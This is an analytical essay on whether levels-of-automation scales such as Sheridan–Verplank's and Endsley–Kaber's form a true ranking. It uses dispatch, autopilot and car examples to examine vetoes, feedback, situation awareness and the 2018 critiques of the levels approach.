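| Level | 80 metres between cars | 50 metres between cars |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,280 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The wait did no harm at 80 metres, but at 50 metres it made level 6 almost as dangerous as level 4. The 1,280 collisions match the number of simulated drivers who were too inactive or panicked to brake.

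That result depends on a margin of about a metre. If the driver does nothing, the gap shrinks by about 51 metres with a two-second wait, 40 metres with a one-second wait and 27 metres with no wait. These distances follow from the paper's figures for speed and braking, assuming that the ordinary brake stays on during the wait. A one-second window would therefore have prevented all 1,280 collisions.

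Inagaki and colleagues doubt that shortening the window would solve the problem, because one second may not be enough for a person to hear an alert, understand it and act. In their model, even the quickest driver needs 1.35 seconds. With a one-second window, a system nominally at level 6 would in practice be at level 6.5.

They left level 7 out of the simulation because it would brake at the same time as level 6.5. Neither level allows a veto, so they share a row in the table of responses above. The original step from 6 to 7 combined two changes, the loss of the veto and the loss of advance notice, and level 6.5 separates them. A veto without notice would be useless, since nobody can object to an action they don't know about. The three remaining combinations are notice with a veto, notice alone, and neither, and they are in order if we count each loss as more automation.

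Finding a missing level is therefore not evidence against the order. If a mineralogist found a stone harder than topaz and softer than corundum, it would go between 8 and 9 on Mohs's scale, and the other stones would stay in the same order. The missing level does show that the original ten were incomplete and that the step from 6 to 7 was larger than it looked. Nobody measured the distances between levels, so 6.5 need not be the midpoint. Inagaki and colleagues could have called the new level 6.1 or 6.9, or renumbered the list from 1 to 11, without changing the order.

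A design with no clear place on the list would be a bigger problem for the ranking. Suppose a computer sends an ambulance at once, tells the dispatcher, and lets the dispatcher recall it during the next minute. This design is at level 7 because it acts before anyone can object. But if recalling an ambulance takes as long as cancelling one did in the invented example, the dispatcher has a 99.8% chance of recalling it within the minute, compared with a 39% chance of stopping it under a five-second veto at level 6.

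The level 7 dispatcher can thus undo more mistakes, though this wastes some driving. If nobody can take an action back, as with firing a missile, a person can control its results only by preventing it from starting. The levels rank how far a person can prevent an action from starting, and this matches how far the person can control its results only when the action can't be undone.

### Best for speed, best for workload

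In 2001 Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a simulated emergency at a nuclear power plant. A tube had burst in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor passes through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. The official procedure has seven steps, each with several parts. The researchers modelled one part, shutting off the flow of coolant through a pipe. This involves sending a command to close a valve, moving the valve and checking its state.

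Inagaki explains that, for each level, the researchers drew a network of tasks for the operator and the automation, with branching points for decisions. They then ran each network many times, varying how reliable the operator and the automation were. The software also estimated the operator's mental workload from moment to moment, on the theory that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resource, such as language.

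Level 6 had the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, and level 7 was best for workload. No real operators took part, so the results depend on the assumptions built into the network. They also cover only one small part of one procedure and wouldn't justify choosing level 6 or 7 for nuclear plants in general.

Level 6 was faster than level 7 despite its waiting time, possibly because a veto prevents mistakes that take a long time to correct. Suppose the automation needs 10 seconds to close a valve, and level 6 adds a 5-second wait beforehand. If the automation is about to close the wrong valve, an operator at level 6 always vetoes it just before the wait ends, then takes 30 seconds to do the job by hand. An operator at level 7 spends a further 60 seconds finding and undoing the mistake. If *p* is the probability of a mistake, the expected times are 15 + 20*p* seconds at level 6 and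 10 + 60*p* seconds at level 7. Level 6 is therefore faster only if the automation is wrong more than 12.5% of the time.

The best execution rule can even change during a single take-off. If an engine fails on the runway, the pilots have one or two seconds to decide whether to stop. They should stop at speeds up to a threshold called V1 and take off beyond it. Inagaki analysed the expected losses mathematically, allowing for false alarms and hesitant pilots. Inagaki concluded that the pilot should have authority well below V1, and that the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

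The level of automation may also affect how people behave. In the car simulation with 50 metres between cars, there were 1,280 collisions at level 6 and 1,478 at level 4 when drivers relaxed equally quickly. Inagaki and colleagues suggest that drivers who know the car will brake for them may relax sooner. If drivers relaxed after ten uneventful slowdowns at level 6 but only after twenty at level 4, there would be 1,280 collisions at level 6 and 19 at level 4. The simulation assumed these rates of relaxing, so it estimates the effect of drivers relaxing sooner but gives no evidence that they do.

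None of this counts against the order of levels 5, 6 and 7 as descriptions. Doses of a drug are in order by weight, even if the middle dose works best and the lowest has the fewest side effects. Similarly, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki found that the middle of their three levels was the fastest. That level would stay in the middle under any renumbering that preserves their order, so the finding is meaningful even if the levels are only ordinal. The order would be wrong only if level 5 automated something that level 6 leaves to the person, or level 6 automated something that level 7 leaves to the person. Measuring speed cannot show this, because it depends on what the levels are defined to include.

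## Levels 7 to 10: what the person is told

At level 7, the dispatcher's computer sends a crew immediately and then displays a message on the screen. At level 8, it sends the same crew at the same moment, but the dispatcher has to open a list of recent actions to find out. At level 9, a message appears only if the computer's program rates the journey worth reporting. The dispatcher cannot veto the journey at any of these levels, so the steps from 7 to 8 and from 8 to 9 change only the feedback.

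The 1978 wording, as reproduced in *Human control of AI systems*, states more clearly than the short list that the computer "does the whole job" at levels 7, 8 and 9. The 1978 and 2000 wordings differ slightly at level 9, where the computer decides what to tell the person in the 1978 version and whether to tell them anything in the 2000 version. A program that reports every journey but leaves out the delays would fit level 9 in the 1978 wording but level 7 in the 2000 wording, because it always tells the person something.

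### Are the feedback rules in order?

The table shows whether the person finds out what happened, depending on whether they ask and whether the computer rates it as worth reporting. It is based on a literal reading of the 2000 wording.

| Level | Person asks, computer thinks it worth reporting | Person asks, computer does not | Person doesn't ask, computer thinks it worth reporting | Person doesn't ask, computer does not |
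|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

At level 7 the system always informs the person, so this level belongs at one end. Levels 8 and 9 can't be ranked against each other, because which one tells the person more depends on the person. A dispatcher who never opens the list learns nothing at level 8 and may learn something at level 9, while a curious dispatcher learns more at level 8. Levels 4 to 7 can be ranked because each keeps every "yes" from the level before.

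One can still rank level 9 above level 8 by what the person can be sure of finding out. At level 7 that is everything, at level 8 it is everything they ask about, and at level 9 it is nothing. This ranking is reasonable, but it measures the person's access to information rather than the computer's work, and it assumes that people know when to ask.

The levels fall in a different order when ranked by who decides whether a message appears. At level 7 the designer has already decided, at level 8 the person decides, and at level 9 the computer decides. Level 8 therefore gives the person more control over messages than level 7 does.

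### What level 10 adds

In the 1978 wording, the computer at level 10 does the whole job "if it decides it should be done", and then tells the person if it decides that the person should know. The feedback rule is much the same as at level 9, but the computer now also decides whether to act at all. At level 9, the computer picks a crew and sends it when the dispatcher passes on a call, whereas at level 10 it might conclude that the caller needs a pharmacist and send nobody.

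The 1978 wording mentions informing the person only when the computer does the job, so a dispatcher who hears nothing from a level 10 computer can't tell whether it sent a crew without saying so or decided not to send one.

Letting the computer decide whether to act is a larger change than any between levels 7 and 9, and designers can combine it with other execution rules. For example, the A350's emergency descent starts without a request from the pilots, but it is at level 6 because they can cancel it.

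In the 2000 wording of level 10, the computer decides everything and acts autonomously, "ignoring the human". "Everything" could include whether to act, but "ignoring" could mean that the computer takes no instructions, gives no reports, or both. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a review of decision software for hospitals, takes level 10 to mean that the machine acts without informing the user. On that reading, a computer that chose to report every action could not be at level 10, but under the 1978 wording it could.

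*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* gives another of Sheridan's wordings, in which the computer at the top level selects and executes the task and decides whether to tell the human. That is almost exactly level 9 in the 2000 list, so the same dispatch program could be at level 9 or 10, depending on which list a researcher used.

In the 1978 scale, level 10 ranks above level 9 regardless of how feedback is treated, because the computer takes over a decision and gives none back to the person. If level 10 differs from level 9 only in that the computer never reports to the person, the ranking depends on whether not reporting counts as more automation.

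### Silence as a property of the display

Suppose two aircraft have identical autopilots that hold the same course and make the same corrections, but the crew of one switches off its message log. The autopilot with the log on is at level 7. The other never reports anything, so it would be at level 10 under the healthcare review's interpretation. A screen failure in mid-flight would also move an autopilot from level 7 to level 10, although it wouldn't automate any more of the flight.

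Other scales differ on whether telling the person affects the level. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey on automating judges' decisions, uses a scale with separate levels for each stage of a decision. At its "high" level of information acquisition, the computer gathers, filters and prioritises information and displays it. At its "full" level, it does the same work but displays nothing. Kaber and Endsley's ten levels divide up four functions, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* lists as monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Telling the person is not one of these functions, so switching off the log would not change the autopilot's level.

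One can also argue for ranking the silent autopilot lower. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman studied autopilots that dealt with a growing fault without drawing attention to it. In one incident, which a captain reported to NASA in 1987, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and its autopilot kept turning the control wheel to hold the aircraft level. To signal that it was correcting more than usual, the autopilot would have had to monitor its own corrections as well as the aircraft. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Norman concludes that good feedback requires more sophisticated automation. He writes that any competent programmer could add a warning for this fault, but that nobody at the time knew how to build a system that would detect faults nobody had anticipated.

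An autopilot that reports its actions does everything a silent one does, plus the reporting. If automation means the amount of work the machine does, the reporting autopilot is more automated, and the ten-level scale is wrong to rank the silent one higher.

The best defence of level 9 is that deciding what to report is also work. In Inagaki's example, an engine catches fire during take-off and the sensors detect it, but the system delays the fire bell while the pilots are busy. The bell rings only once the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or perhaps 25 seconds after it passes the decision speed V1. The bell reports a fault rather than an action by the computer, but a dispatch program could sort its own reports in the same way, sparing the dispatcher some of that work.

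This defence covers level 9 only where the program sorts its reports, not where somebody has switched off the log, although the dispatcher may see the same blank screen in both cases. It doesn't apply to level 8 either, because a program needs no judgement to store its messages in a list until someone opens it.

### Feedback as part of human control

A defender of the scale can give up the claim about the computer's work and say that the scale ranks levels by how much control the person keeps. A person who isn't told about an action can't intervene next time, so less feedback means less control.

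Control theory supports this. Norman explains that a control loop needs a desired state, a means of moving the system towards it, and feedback that compares the actual state with the desired one. In Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, quoted in *Human control of AI systems*, the person likewise sends the computer occasional commands and receives occasional feedback.

Suppose the dispatch computer's map has the wrong location for a new school, and ten calls come from the school over a month. Each message or log entry gives the place where the crew arrived. At level 7, the dispatcher reads the first message and corrects the map, so only one crew goes to the wrong place. At level 8, a dispatcher who checks the log after every fifth call finds the mistake after five wrong journeys. At level 9, the program relies on the same faulty map to decide what to report, so it detects nothing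 unusual, reports nothing, and sends all ten crews to the wrong place. The computer works in the same way at all three levels, but the dispatcher has less and less power to correct it.

The fuel leak followed a similar course. The crew could have switched off the autopilot at any time, but at first they had no reason to. Then the second officer said that one tank was emptying even though the engines were drawing fuel from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing, noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right, and had the first officer switch off the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll because by then it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

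So feedback matters to control, but that doesn't make it a weaker form of veto. Some classifications combine the two. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* describes levels 5 to 9 as automated decisions that leave the person possibilities for "influence or information". *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) uses a five-level scale. At level 3, the system acts automatically, reports its progress and lets the person intervene at any time. At level 4, the person is out of the loop. The scale has no level for a system that reports its progress but doesn't let the person intervene, or one that lets the person intervene but doesn't report.

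Both arrangements are possible. A dispatch computer could report every journey in full but accept no commands. If its map were wrong, the dispatcher would read accurate reports of ten wrong journeys without being able to stop the computer or correct the map. Another computer could wait for approval but never report the outcome. The dispatcher might approve sending the north crew to the school, never hear that the crew drove to the wrong place, and approve the next nine journeys too.

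Ten crews go to the wrong place in either case. If the first computer accepted corrections, or the second reported where its crews arrived, the number would fall to one. The dispatcher needs both information and the power to act on it, and having more of one can't make up for lacking the other.

The two computers also let the dispatcher deal with different mistakes. If the computer picks a crew that the dispatcher knows is off duty, the dispatcher can refuse it with the approval system but not with the reporting system. If a crew arrives at the wrong place, the dispatcher with the reporting system can phone the school and ask a teacher to drive the child to hospital, while the dispatcher with the approval system doesn't know that the crew went to the wrong place. The approval system is better for preventing actions and the reporting system is better for coping with their results, so the two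 are incomparable even as forms of human control.

The ten-level scale nevertheless puts the approval system at level 5 and the reporting system at level 7 or above. That ranking depends on a judgement that the execution rule matters more than feedback. The reply therefore holds only where the execution rule stays the same, as it does from level 7 to level 9. Extra information can add to the person's control at those levels, but it doesn't follow that losing a veto and losing a report are steps along one dimension.

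Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich's later work on coactive design, an approach to building machines that work with people as a team, has separate terms for these abilities. Observability means one party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and the task. Directability means one party can influence what the other does. The computer that accepts no commands is observable but not directable, and the one that never reports outcomes is directable but poorly observable. Designers using this approach ask who needs to observe what, and turning on a message log doesn't settle that question.

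Shneiderman's proposal to treat automation and human control as separate dimensions, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), also fits the upper levels, because between levels 7 and 9 the person can lose control without the computer doing more work.

### What a loss of awareness would mean

Suppose people supervise the same dispatch computer at levels 7, 8 and 9, and their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening in the system and what will happen next) falls as the level rises. The computer's work and the execution rule stayed the same, so the fall must come from the change in feedback. Restoring the messages might reverse it, even with the computer still sending crews automatically.

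A report that "awareness fell as automation increased" would leave out this remedy. To restore awareness, a designer who read it might go back to level 5 and make the dispatcher approve every journey, which would slow down every ambulance when only some messages were missing.

Norman made a similar argument about aviation, where people were blaming accidents on too much automation. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

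Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, someone or something else is flying the aircraft in both cases. But a first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have looked for the reason. Norman concludes that the cause is the lack of continual feedback and interaction, not automation itself.

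He supports this with a crash in which automation played no part. In 1979 a commuter aircraft came in too low at Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and the captain did not respond to the first officer's remarks. The captain was incapacitated, but he rarely answered anyway, so his silence did not seem strange. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during the approach, and 25% of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took 30 seconds to four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

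These cases show that people can lose track of a flight because nobody tells them what is happening, with or without an autopilot. The Cape Cod crash and the United study also show that a human pilot can be as uninformative as a machine. The cases are weaker evidence that feedback would have been enough, because Norman chose the incidents to illustrate his argument, and his comparison between the autopilot and the first officer was a thought experiment that he still hoped to run as a real experiment.

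The fuel leak raises a further difficulty, because the crew could see what the autopilot was doing. It turned the same control wheel that the pilots used. If moving pedals are enough to put Boeing's automatic rudder at level 7, this autopilot was at level 7 too. Yet nobody noticed the wheel until the second officer had spoken about the fuel. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a Boeing 727 simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, despite having read the accident report.

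Level 7 therefore doesn't guarantee awareness, even though it requires more feedback than any other level at which the computer acts without a veto. Adding messages may not help. Norman criticises cockpits in which each instrument has its own alarm, since the alarms multiply and people find them unreliable. Suppose a dispatch computer produces 200 messages in a shift, of which two concern serious problems, and the dispatcher has time to read 20. At level 7, a dispatcher who picks messages at random will see 0.2 of the serious ones on average. If a level 9 program shows only 20 messages and includes both serious ones, the dispatcher will see both. If the program wrongly leaves one out, the dispatcher will still see the other, which is five times the level 7 average.

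Awareness could thus rise between levels 7 and 9 if the program chose well when to inform the person. A level specifies when the program sends messages, but awareness also depends on what the messages contain and whether people notice them. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, is more specific than the scale. It requires automated systems to let users monitor status and trends as needed, and to make failures unmistakable. The 747's crew lacked information about trends. The chapter also recommends that a system that has gone a long time without incidents show that it is still monitoring.

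Better feedback may not help a person who has stopped paying attention. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman summarizes the same article differently, as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors become complacent. The FAA also warns that highly reliable automation can make people less vigilant, and that their monitoring can deteriorate in as little as 20 minutes. It recommends giving them an active part in control.

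Complacency of this kind could arise as easily at level 7 as at level 9, because the person has equally little to do at both. Restoring the messages could recover the awareness people lost between levels 7 and 9, but perhaps not the awareness they lost when the computer took over the action. An experiment comparing level 5 with level 9 could not separate the two losses unless it also varied feedback within each execution rule.

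Some researchers treat feedback as separate from level. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes varying an automated system's transparency, or how much it reveals to the person, during use. The paper distinguishes complying with a machine's suggestion from relying on an action the machine takes itself. In both cases, people may trust the machine more than its reliability warrants. From level 7 upward, they can only rely on it, and without reports they have little evidence for judging whether they should.

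Experimenters may have to build their own systems to compare levels 7 to 10. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) looked at software in which people and computers explore data together through charts. The most automated systems it found were at level 7, meaning they acted on their own and informed the user.

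## Testing the order on several dimensions at once

Each part of the ten-level scale is roughly in order, but the parts cover different dimensions. We can test the whole scale by scoring every level on each dimension and checking whether any score falls from one level to the next. If none does, each level dominates the ones below it, and we can order the levels without deciding whether a veto matters more than a message.

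### Four numbers for each level

The coding below is only an illustration, and someone else might divide the levels differently.

- **Option generation** is 0 if the person finds the options and 1 if the computer does.
- **Selection** is 0 if the computer discards nothing, 1 if it cuts the options to a few, and 2 if it picks one.
- **Execution rule** is 0 if the person carries out the action. It is 1 if the computer does so on approval, 2 if it does so unless vetoed, and 3 if it does so automatically.
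- **Withheld feedback** is 0 if the person always finds out what the computer did, 1 if they have to ask, 2 if the computer decides whether to tell them, and 3 if it never tells them.

| Level | Option generation | Selection | Execution rule | Withheld feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
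| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each step raises one number by one and leaves the others unchanged. So on this coding, all 45 pairs of the ten descriptions are in the same order as their level numbers.

The result depends partly on how one reads the feedback rules. The coding ranks level 9 above level 8 by what the person can be sure of finding out. If the rules are read literally, those two levels cannot be ranked against each other, but the other 44 pairs stay in order.

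The direction of the last column matters more, because levels 7 to 10 have the same first three numbers. Their order depends entirely on counting less reporting as more automation. If reporting counted as automated work instead, level 10 would be the least automated of the four.

The coding also relies on assumptions where the wording of the 2000 list is incomplete. For example, the table codes a level 5 computer as reporting back after it acts, which the list doesn't specify. A level 5 computer that never reports the outcome would be coded 1, 2, 1, 3, and level 7 would no longer dominate it. Similarly, the program that suggests whichever crew is based in the caller's district might be coded 0, 2, 0, 0, which is incomparable with level 2. The order therefore holds for the ten descriptions as coded, but two machines that engineers have labelled 5 and 7 may still be incomparable.

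The 1978 wording of level 10 doesn't fit the table, because under that wording the computer also decides whether to do the job at all. The table would need a fifth column for this decision, with 0 for levels 1 to 9 and 1 for level 10. The feedback number for level 10 would stay at 2, as at level 9. Moving from level 9 to level 10 would still raise one number by one, so the levels would still be in order.

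### Ninety-six combinations

The four columns allow 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 96 combinations, of which the ten levels use ten. Getting from the bottom combination to the top one takes one step in option generation, two in selection, three in execution and three in feedback. These nine steps can come in

9! ÷ (1! × 2! × 3! × 3!) = 5,040

different orders. Every one of them produces a list of ten levels in which each level dominates the one below, and the Sheridan–Verplank list is one of the 5,040.

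Another list might automate execution first. At levels 2 to 4 the person would still find and choose the action. The computer would carry it out at level 2 if the person approved, at level 3 unless the person vetoed it, and at level 4 automatically. At level 5 the computer would also produce the options, at level 6 it would narrow them to a few, and at level 7 it would pick one. From level 7 on, the two lists would be the same.

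The thermostat had no obvious level in the 2000 wording, but it is at level 4 on this other list, assuming a light shows when the boiler is on. The satellite navigator, which finds routes and picks one but leaves the driving to the driver, is at level 4 on the published list. The two devices are incomparable, even though both lists are perfectly ordered and each device is at level 4 on its own list.

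Most pairs of combinations are not comparable. The 96 combinations make 96 × 95 ÷ 2 = 4,560 pairs, and a pair is comparable only if one combination is no higher than the other in every column. A column with *n* possible values has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 ways to choose two values so that the first is no higher than the second, which gives 3, 6, 10 and 10 for the four columns. Multiplying these gives 1,800. Subtracting the 96 cases that match a combination with itself leaves 1,704 comparable pairs, or 37% of the total.

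Two dispatch computers can be incomparable. The first lists all twenty crews and leaves the rest to the dispatcher. The second picks one of three crews that the dispatcher has typed in, sends it at once and reports that it has done so. The first does more to produce options, while the second does more to choose and act. Most people would probably call the second more automated, perhaps with good reason, but they would be judging that choosing and sending count for more than listing. The ten-level scale can't support that judgement because it has no level for the second computer.

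The 37% figure covers all conceivable designs, including some that make little sense. In 18 of the 96 combinations, the computer takes no actions but withholds reports of the actions it has taken. Removing these leaves 78 combinations, with 41% of the pairs comparable and 2,520 paths from bottom to top. The share of comparable pairs could be even higher among systems that engineers actually build, for example if they tend to automate the other functions once they automate one.

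Adding the four numbers and then adding 1 would give each of the 96 combinations a level. This reproduces the published numbers for the ten published levels. It would also put 19 combinations at level 5 and another 19 at level 6, and the navigator and the thermostat would tie with three points each.

But the numbers within a column show only order. The execution rule could just as well assign 0, 2, 4 and 6, which would put the thermostat ahead of the navigator by 6 to 3. If selection were scored 0, 2 and 4 instead, the navigator would lead by 5 to 3. Just as the price of a square metre decided which flat came first, such recoding can decide which system ranks higher, but only when the two are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other.

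### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

The Sheridan–Verplank levels pass the test partly because they change one thing at a time. The ten levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* are a harder case because they mix functions more freely. Endsley and Kaber assign each of four functions to the person, the computer or both. The functions include monitoring, which means keeping track of the system's state, and implementing, which means carrying out the chosen action. In the last column of the table, 0 stands for the person, 1 for both and 2 for the computer.

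| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person | 0 0 0 0 |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both | 1 0 0 1 |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer | 1 0 0 2 |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both | 1 1 0 1 |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer | 1 1 0 2 |
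| 6. Blended decision-making | Both | Both | Both | Computer | 1 1 1 2 |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer | 1 2 0 2 |
| 8. Automated decision-making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer | 1 1 2 2 |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer | 1 2 2 2 |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | 2 2 2 2 |

Dominance puts 42 of the 45 pairs in order. The exceptions are:

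- **Batch processing and shared control.** Shared control automates more of the generating and less of the implementing.
- **Blended decision-making and rigid system.** The rigid system automates more of the generating and less of the selecting.
- **Rigid system and automated decision-making.** The same is true of this pair.

Batch processing and shared control can be ranked in either order. The rigid system can go below blended decision-making, above automated decision-making, or between them. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 rankings that are consistent with every case of dominance, including the published one. So Endsley and Kaber's numbering contains no mistake, but three of its comparisons depend on a judgement about which function matters more.

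To work out what that judgement has to be, suppose each step from person to both, or from both to computer, is worth *g* points for generating, *s* for selecting and *i* for implementing. Monitoring is the same at all five levels involved, so we can leave it out.

- Shared control is above batch processing if *g* + *i* > 2*i*, which means *g* > *i*.
- The rigid system is above blended decision-making if 2*g* > *g* + *s*, which means *g* > *s*.
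- Automated decision-making is above the rigid system if *g* + 2*s* > 2*g*, which means *g* < 2*s*.

The published order thus fits someone who values one step in generating more than one step in implementing, and more than one step in selecting but less than two. For example, *g*, *s* and *i* could be 3, 2 and 2. If the three values were equal, shared control would tie with batch processing, and the rigid system would tie with blended decision-making. Someone who thought carrying out the action mattered most, perhaps because the action was firing a weapon, would put batch processing above shared control.

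Ranking "both" between "person" and "computer" is also a choice. One could instead code only whether the computer takes part in a function, so that "both" counts the same as "computer". The published order would then be wrong for blended decision-making (level 6) and the rigid system (level 7). Level 6 would dominate level 7, because the computer takes part in selecting at level 6 but not at level 7.

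One could also count a function as automated only when the person has no part in it, so that "both" counts the same as "person". Batch processing (level 3) would then dominate shared control (level 4), because the person takes part in implementing only at level 4, and the published order would be wrong for that pair instead. The order avoids both objections only if "more automated" combines what the computer has taken on with what the person has given up.

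The list also has no columns for vetoes or reports. Adding them could make more pairs of levels incomparable, but it couldn't put any of the three exceptions in order, because each level in those pairs is already ahead of the other on some function. A claim that a list is in order therefore depends on the choice of dimensions.

### Airlines that gave up their levels

According to the FAA's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), several airlines began with policies for pilots that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After training pilots and flying with these definitions, several of them concluded that they had assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist" and changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation.

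The features include the autopilot, which moves the aircraft's controls, and the flight director, which shows the pilots how to steer. The autothrottle sets engine thrust, and the flight management system works out the route and the descent. Pilots can select these features independently.

If each of the four features could be on or off, there would be 16 settings. A ladder that switched on one feature at a time would pass through only five of them. Of the 120 pairs of settings, 65 (54%) would be comparable. Some aircraft may rule out a few of the settings, but two independent features are enough to produce an incomparable pair. For example, one pilot can steer by hand with the autothrottle on, while another uses the autopilot to steer and sets the thrust by hand.

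The working group found that some airlines required pilots to use the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances. In a partial order, there may be no single highest level. If a fault prevents the crew from using the autopilot and the autothrottle together, they can still use either one alone. Neither setting is above the other, so the pilots can't use the rule to choose between them.

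Pilots can reduce automation in more than one way. Under some policies, pilots who were confused about what the automation was doing were supposed to switch all of it off. The FAA group thought this might be too simple, and that disconnecting the autopilot but leaving the automatic thrust on could sometimes be better. "Go down a level" would be a clear instruction if the levels formed one line, but here a pilot would also need to know which feature to switch off.

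The group based its finding on interviews and other references and doesn't say how many airlines abandoned their levels, so the finding is weak evidence about how common the problem was. The argument about independent features doesn't depend on that number, since anyone can check it on the control panel. The airlines' experience shows that a ranking of a few chosen settings needn't extend to all the settings people use. It doesn't refute the order of the Sheridan–Verplank descriptions, because the airlines had defined their own levels.

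In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos of the FAA argues more generally that linear "or even monotonic" descriptions could misrepresent automation. He treats automation as having at least two dimensions: which function is involved and whether a person or a machine performs it.

Whether Kaliardos is right about monotonic descriptions depends on what one expects of them. One can always number designs so that a design that dominates another gets the higher number. Adding up the four codes does this for the 96 combinations. But a design with a higher number needn't dominate one with a lower number. A reader who takes every difference in level to mean more automation in every respect will be misled, as Kaliardos fears.

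His example is the six levels that car makers use for automated driving. A level 1 car controls either its speed or its steering, and a level 2 car controls both. A car that only steers and a car that only controls its speed are incomparable, but they share level 1. Both still rank correctly below level 2, because a level 2 car does more than either. But the shared level would mislead someone who assumed that any two level 1 cars leave the driver with the same job.

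### Objections to order in the 2018 exchange

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to these problems in 2018. David Kaber, who had drawn up the ten levels above with Mica Endsley, wrote the opening article, and other specialists replied. Some replies discuss whether systems can be put in order, but more discuss the separate question of whether levels help anyone design a system.

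Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning make both kinds of objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They cite the airlines' experience and say they have seen similar difficulties in the process industries, such as nuclear power. A plant in these industries combines automatic protections, controllers, scripts and larger programs. Jamieson and Skraaning consider it speculative to assign such a mixture to one level in an ordinal hierarchy.

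A whole plant may have no single level of automation, even if the levels themselves are in order. Suppose a plant automatically shuts down an overheating pump but asks for approval before opening a valve. The pump protection could be at level 7 and the valve control at level 5. Averaging these to level 6 would imply that operators can veto the plant's actions, which is true of neither function.

Researchers could instead give each function its own level. Endsley's slides in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* show five levels, from fully manual to full autonomy. A designer can choose one for each function, such as data fusion, object recognition, guidance, targeting or assignments.

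This solves the problem of placing a system but makes systems harder to compare. The table shows how quickly comparability falls if each function has five ordered levels and we count every combination equally.

| Number of functions | Possible combinations | Comparable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 67% |
| 3 | 125 | 42% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 15% |

Jamieson and Skraaning foresee this difficulty. They think several hierarchies may describe systems better than one, but warn that researchers could end up with a theory of unique cases instead of general predictions. The table partly supports their worry. If most pairs of systems are incomparable, a rule such as "more automation lowers awareness" makes no prediction about most pairs. It could still make predictions about systems that differ in only one function, and an experimenter can arrange such a comparison.

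Christopher Miller objects that levels cut a complicated problem into separate steps. According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Miller accepts that this can reveal some causal relationships between automation and human performance, but thinks it leaves out details needed to design the interaction. For example, Level 6 covers both a five-second veto window and a thirty-second one. Treating them alike loses information but doesn't put anything in the wrong order, just as school grades lose information about marks but still rank a B above a C.

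Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a model based on degree of automation, a ranking that counts both higher levels and later stages of information processing as more automation. Kaber reports that Wickens wants to simplify the model in some ways and elaborate it in others, to account for sudden changes in how people respond from one level to the next.

A discontinuity is a problem for equal spacing, not for order. If people do about equally well at levels 2, 3 and 4 and much worse at level 5, the levels may still be in order, with the last step having a bigger effect. However, ranking systems by degree of automation raises the same problem as comparing the thermostat with the navigator. If one system automates a later stage and another automates an earlier stage more fully, somebody has to decide how much each difference counts.

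In Kaber's summary, Neelam Naikar says that levels describe who does what, and that designers also need to know who can do what. Systems can rank differently on the two. Suppose one dispatch computer can choose and send crews by itself, but its owner has set it only to list them. Another can only suggest a crew, and it does so. The second is used at a higher level, but the first can do more. Either property could give an ordinal scale, but a list of levels that mixed the two could rank the same pair both ways.

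### Objections to usefulness

Many of the other criticisms would apply even if the levels were in perfect order. Kaber himself collected several of them, and EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reproduces three: that designers should not use some of the levels, that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question. None of these implies that level 6 is less automated than level 5. Similarly, the European Union's fireworks categories are in order of hazard, from F1 (the lowest) to F4, even though only specialists may use F4.

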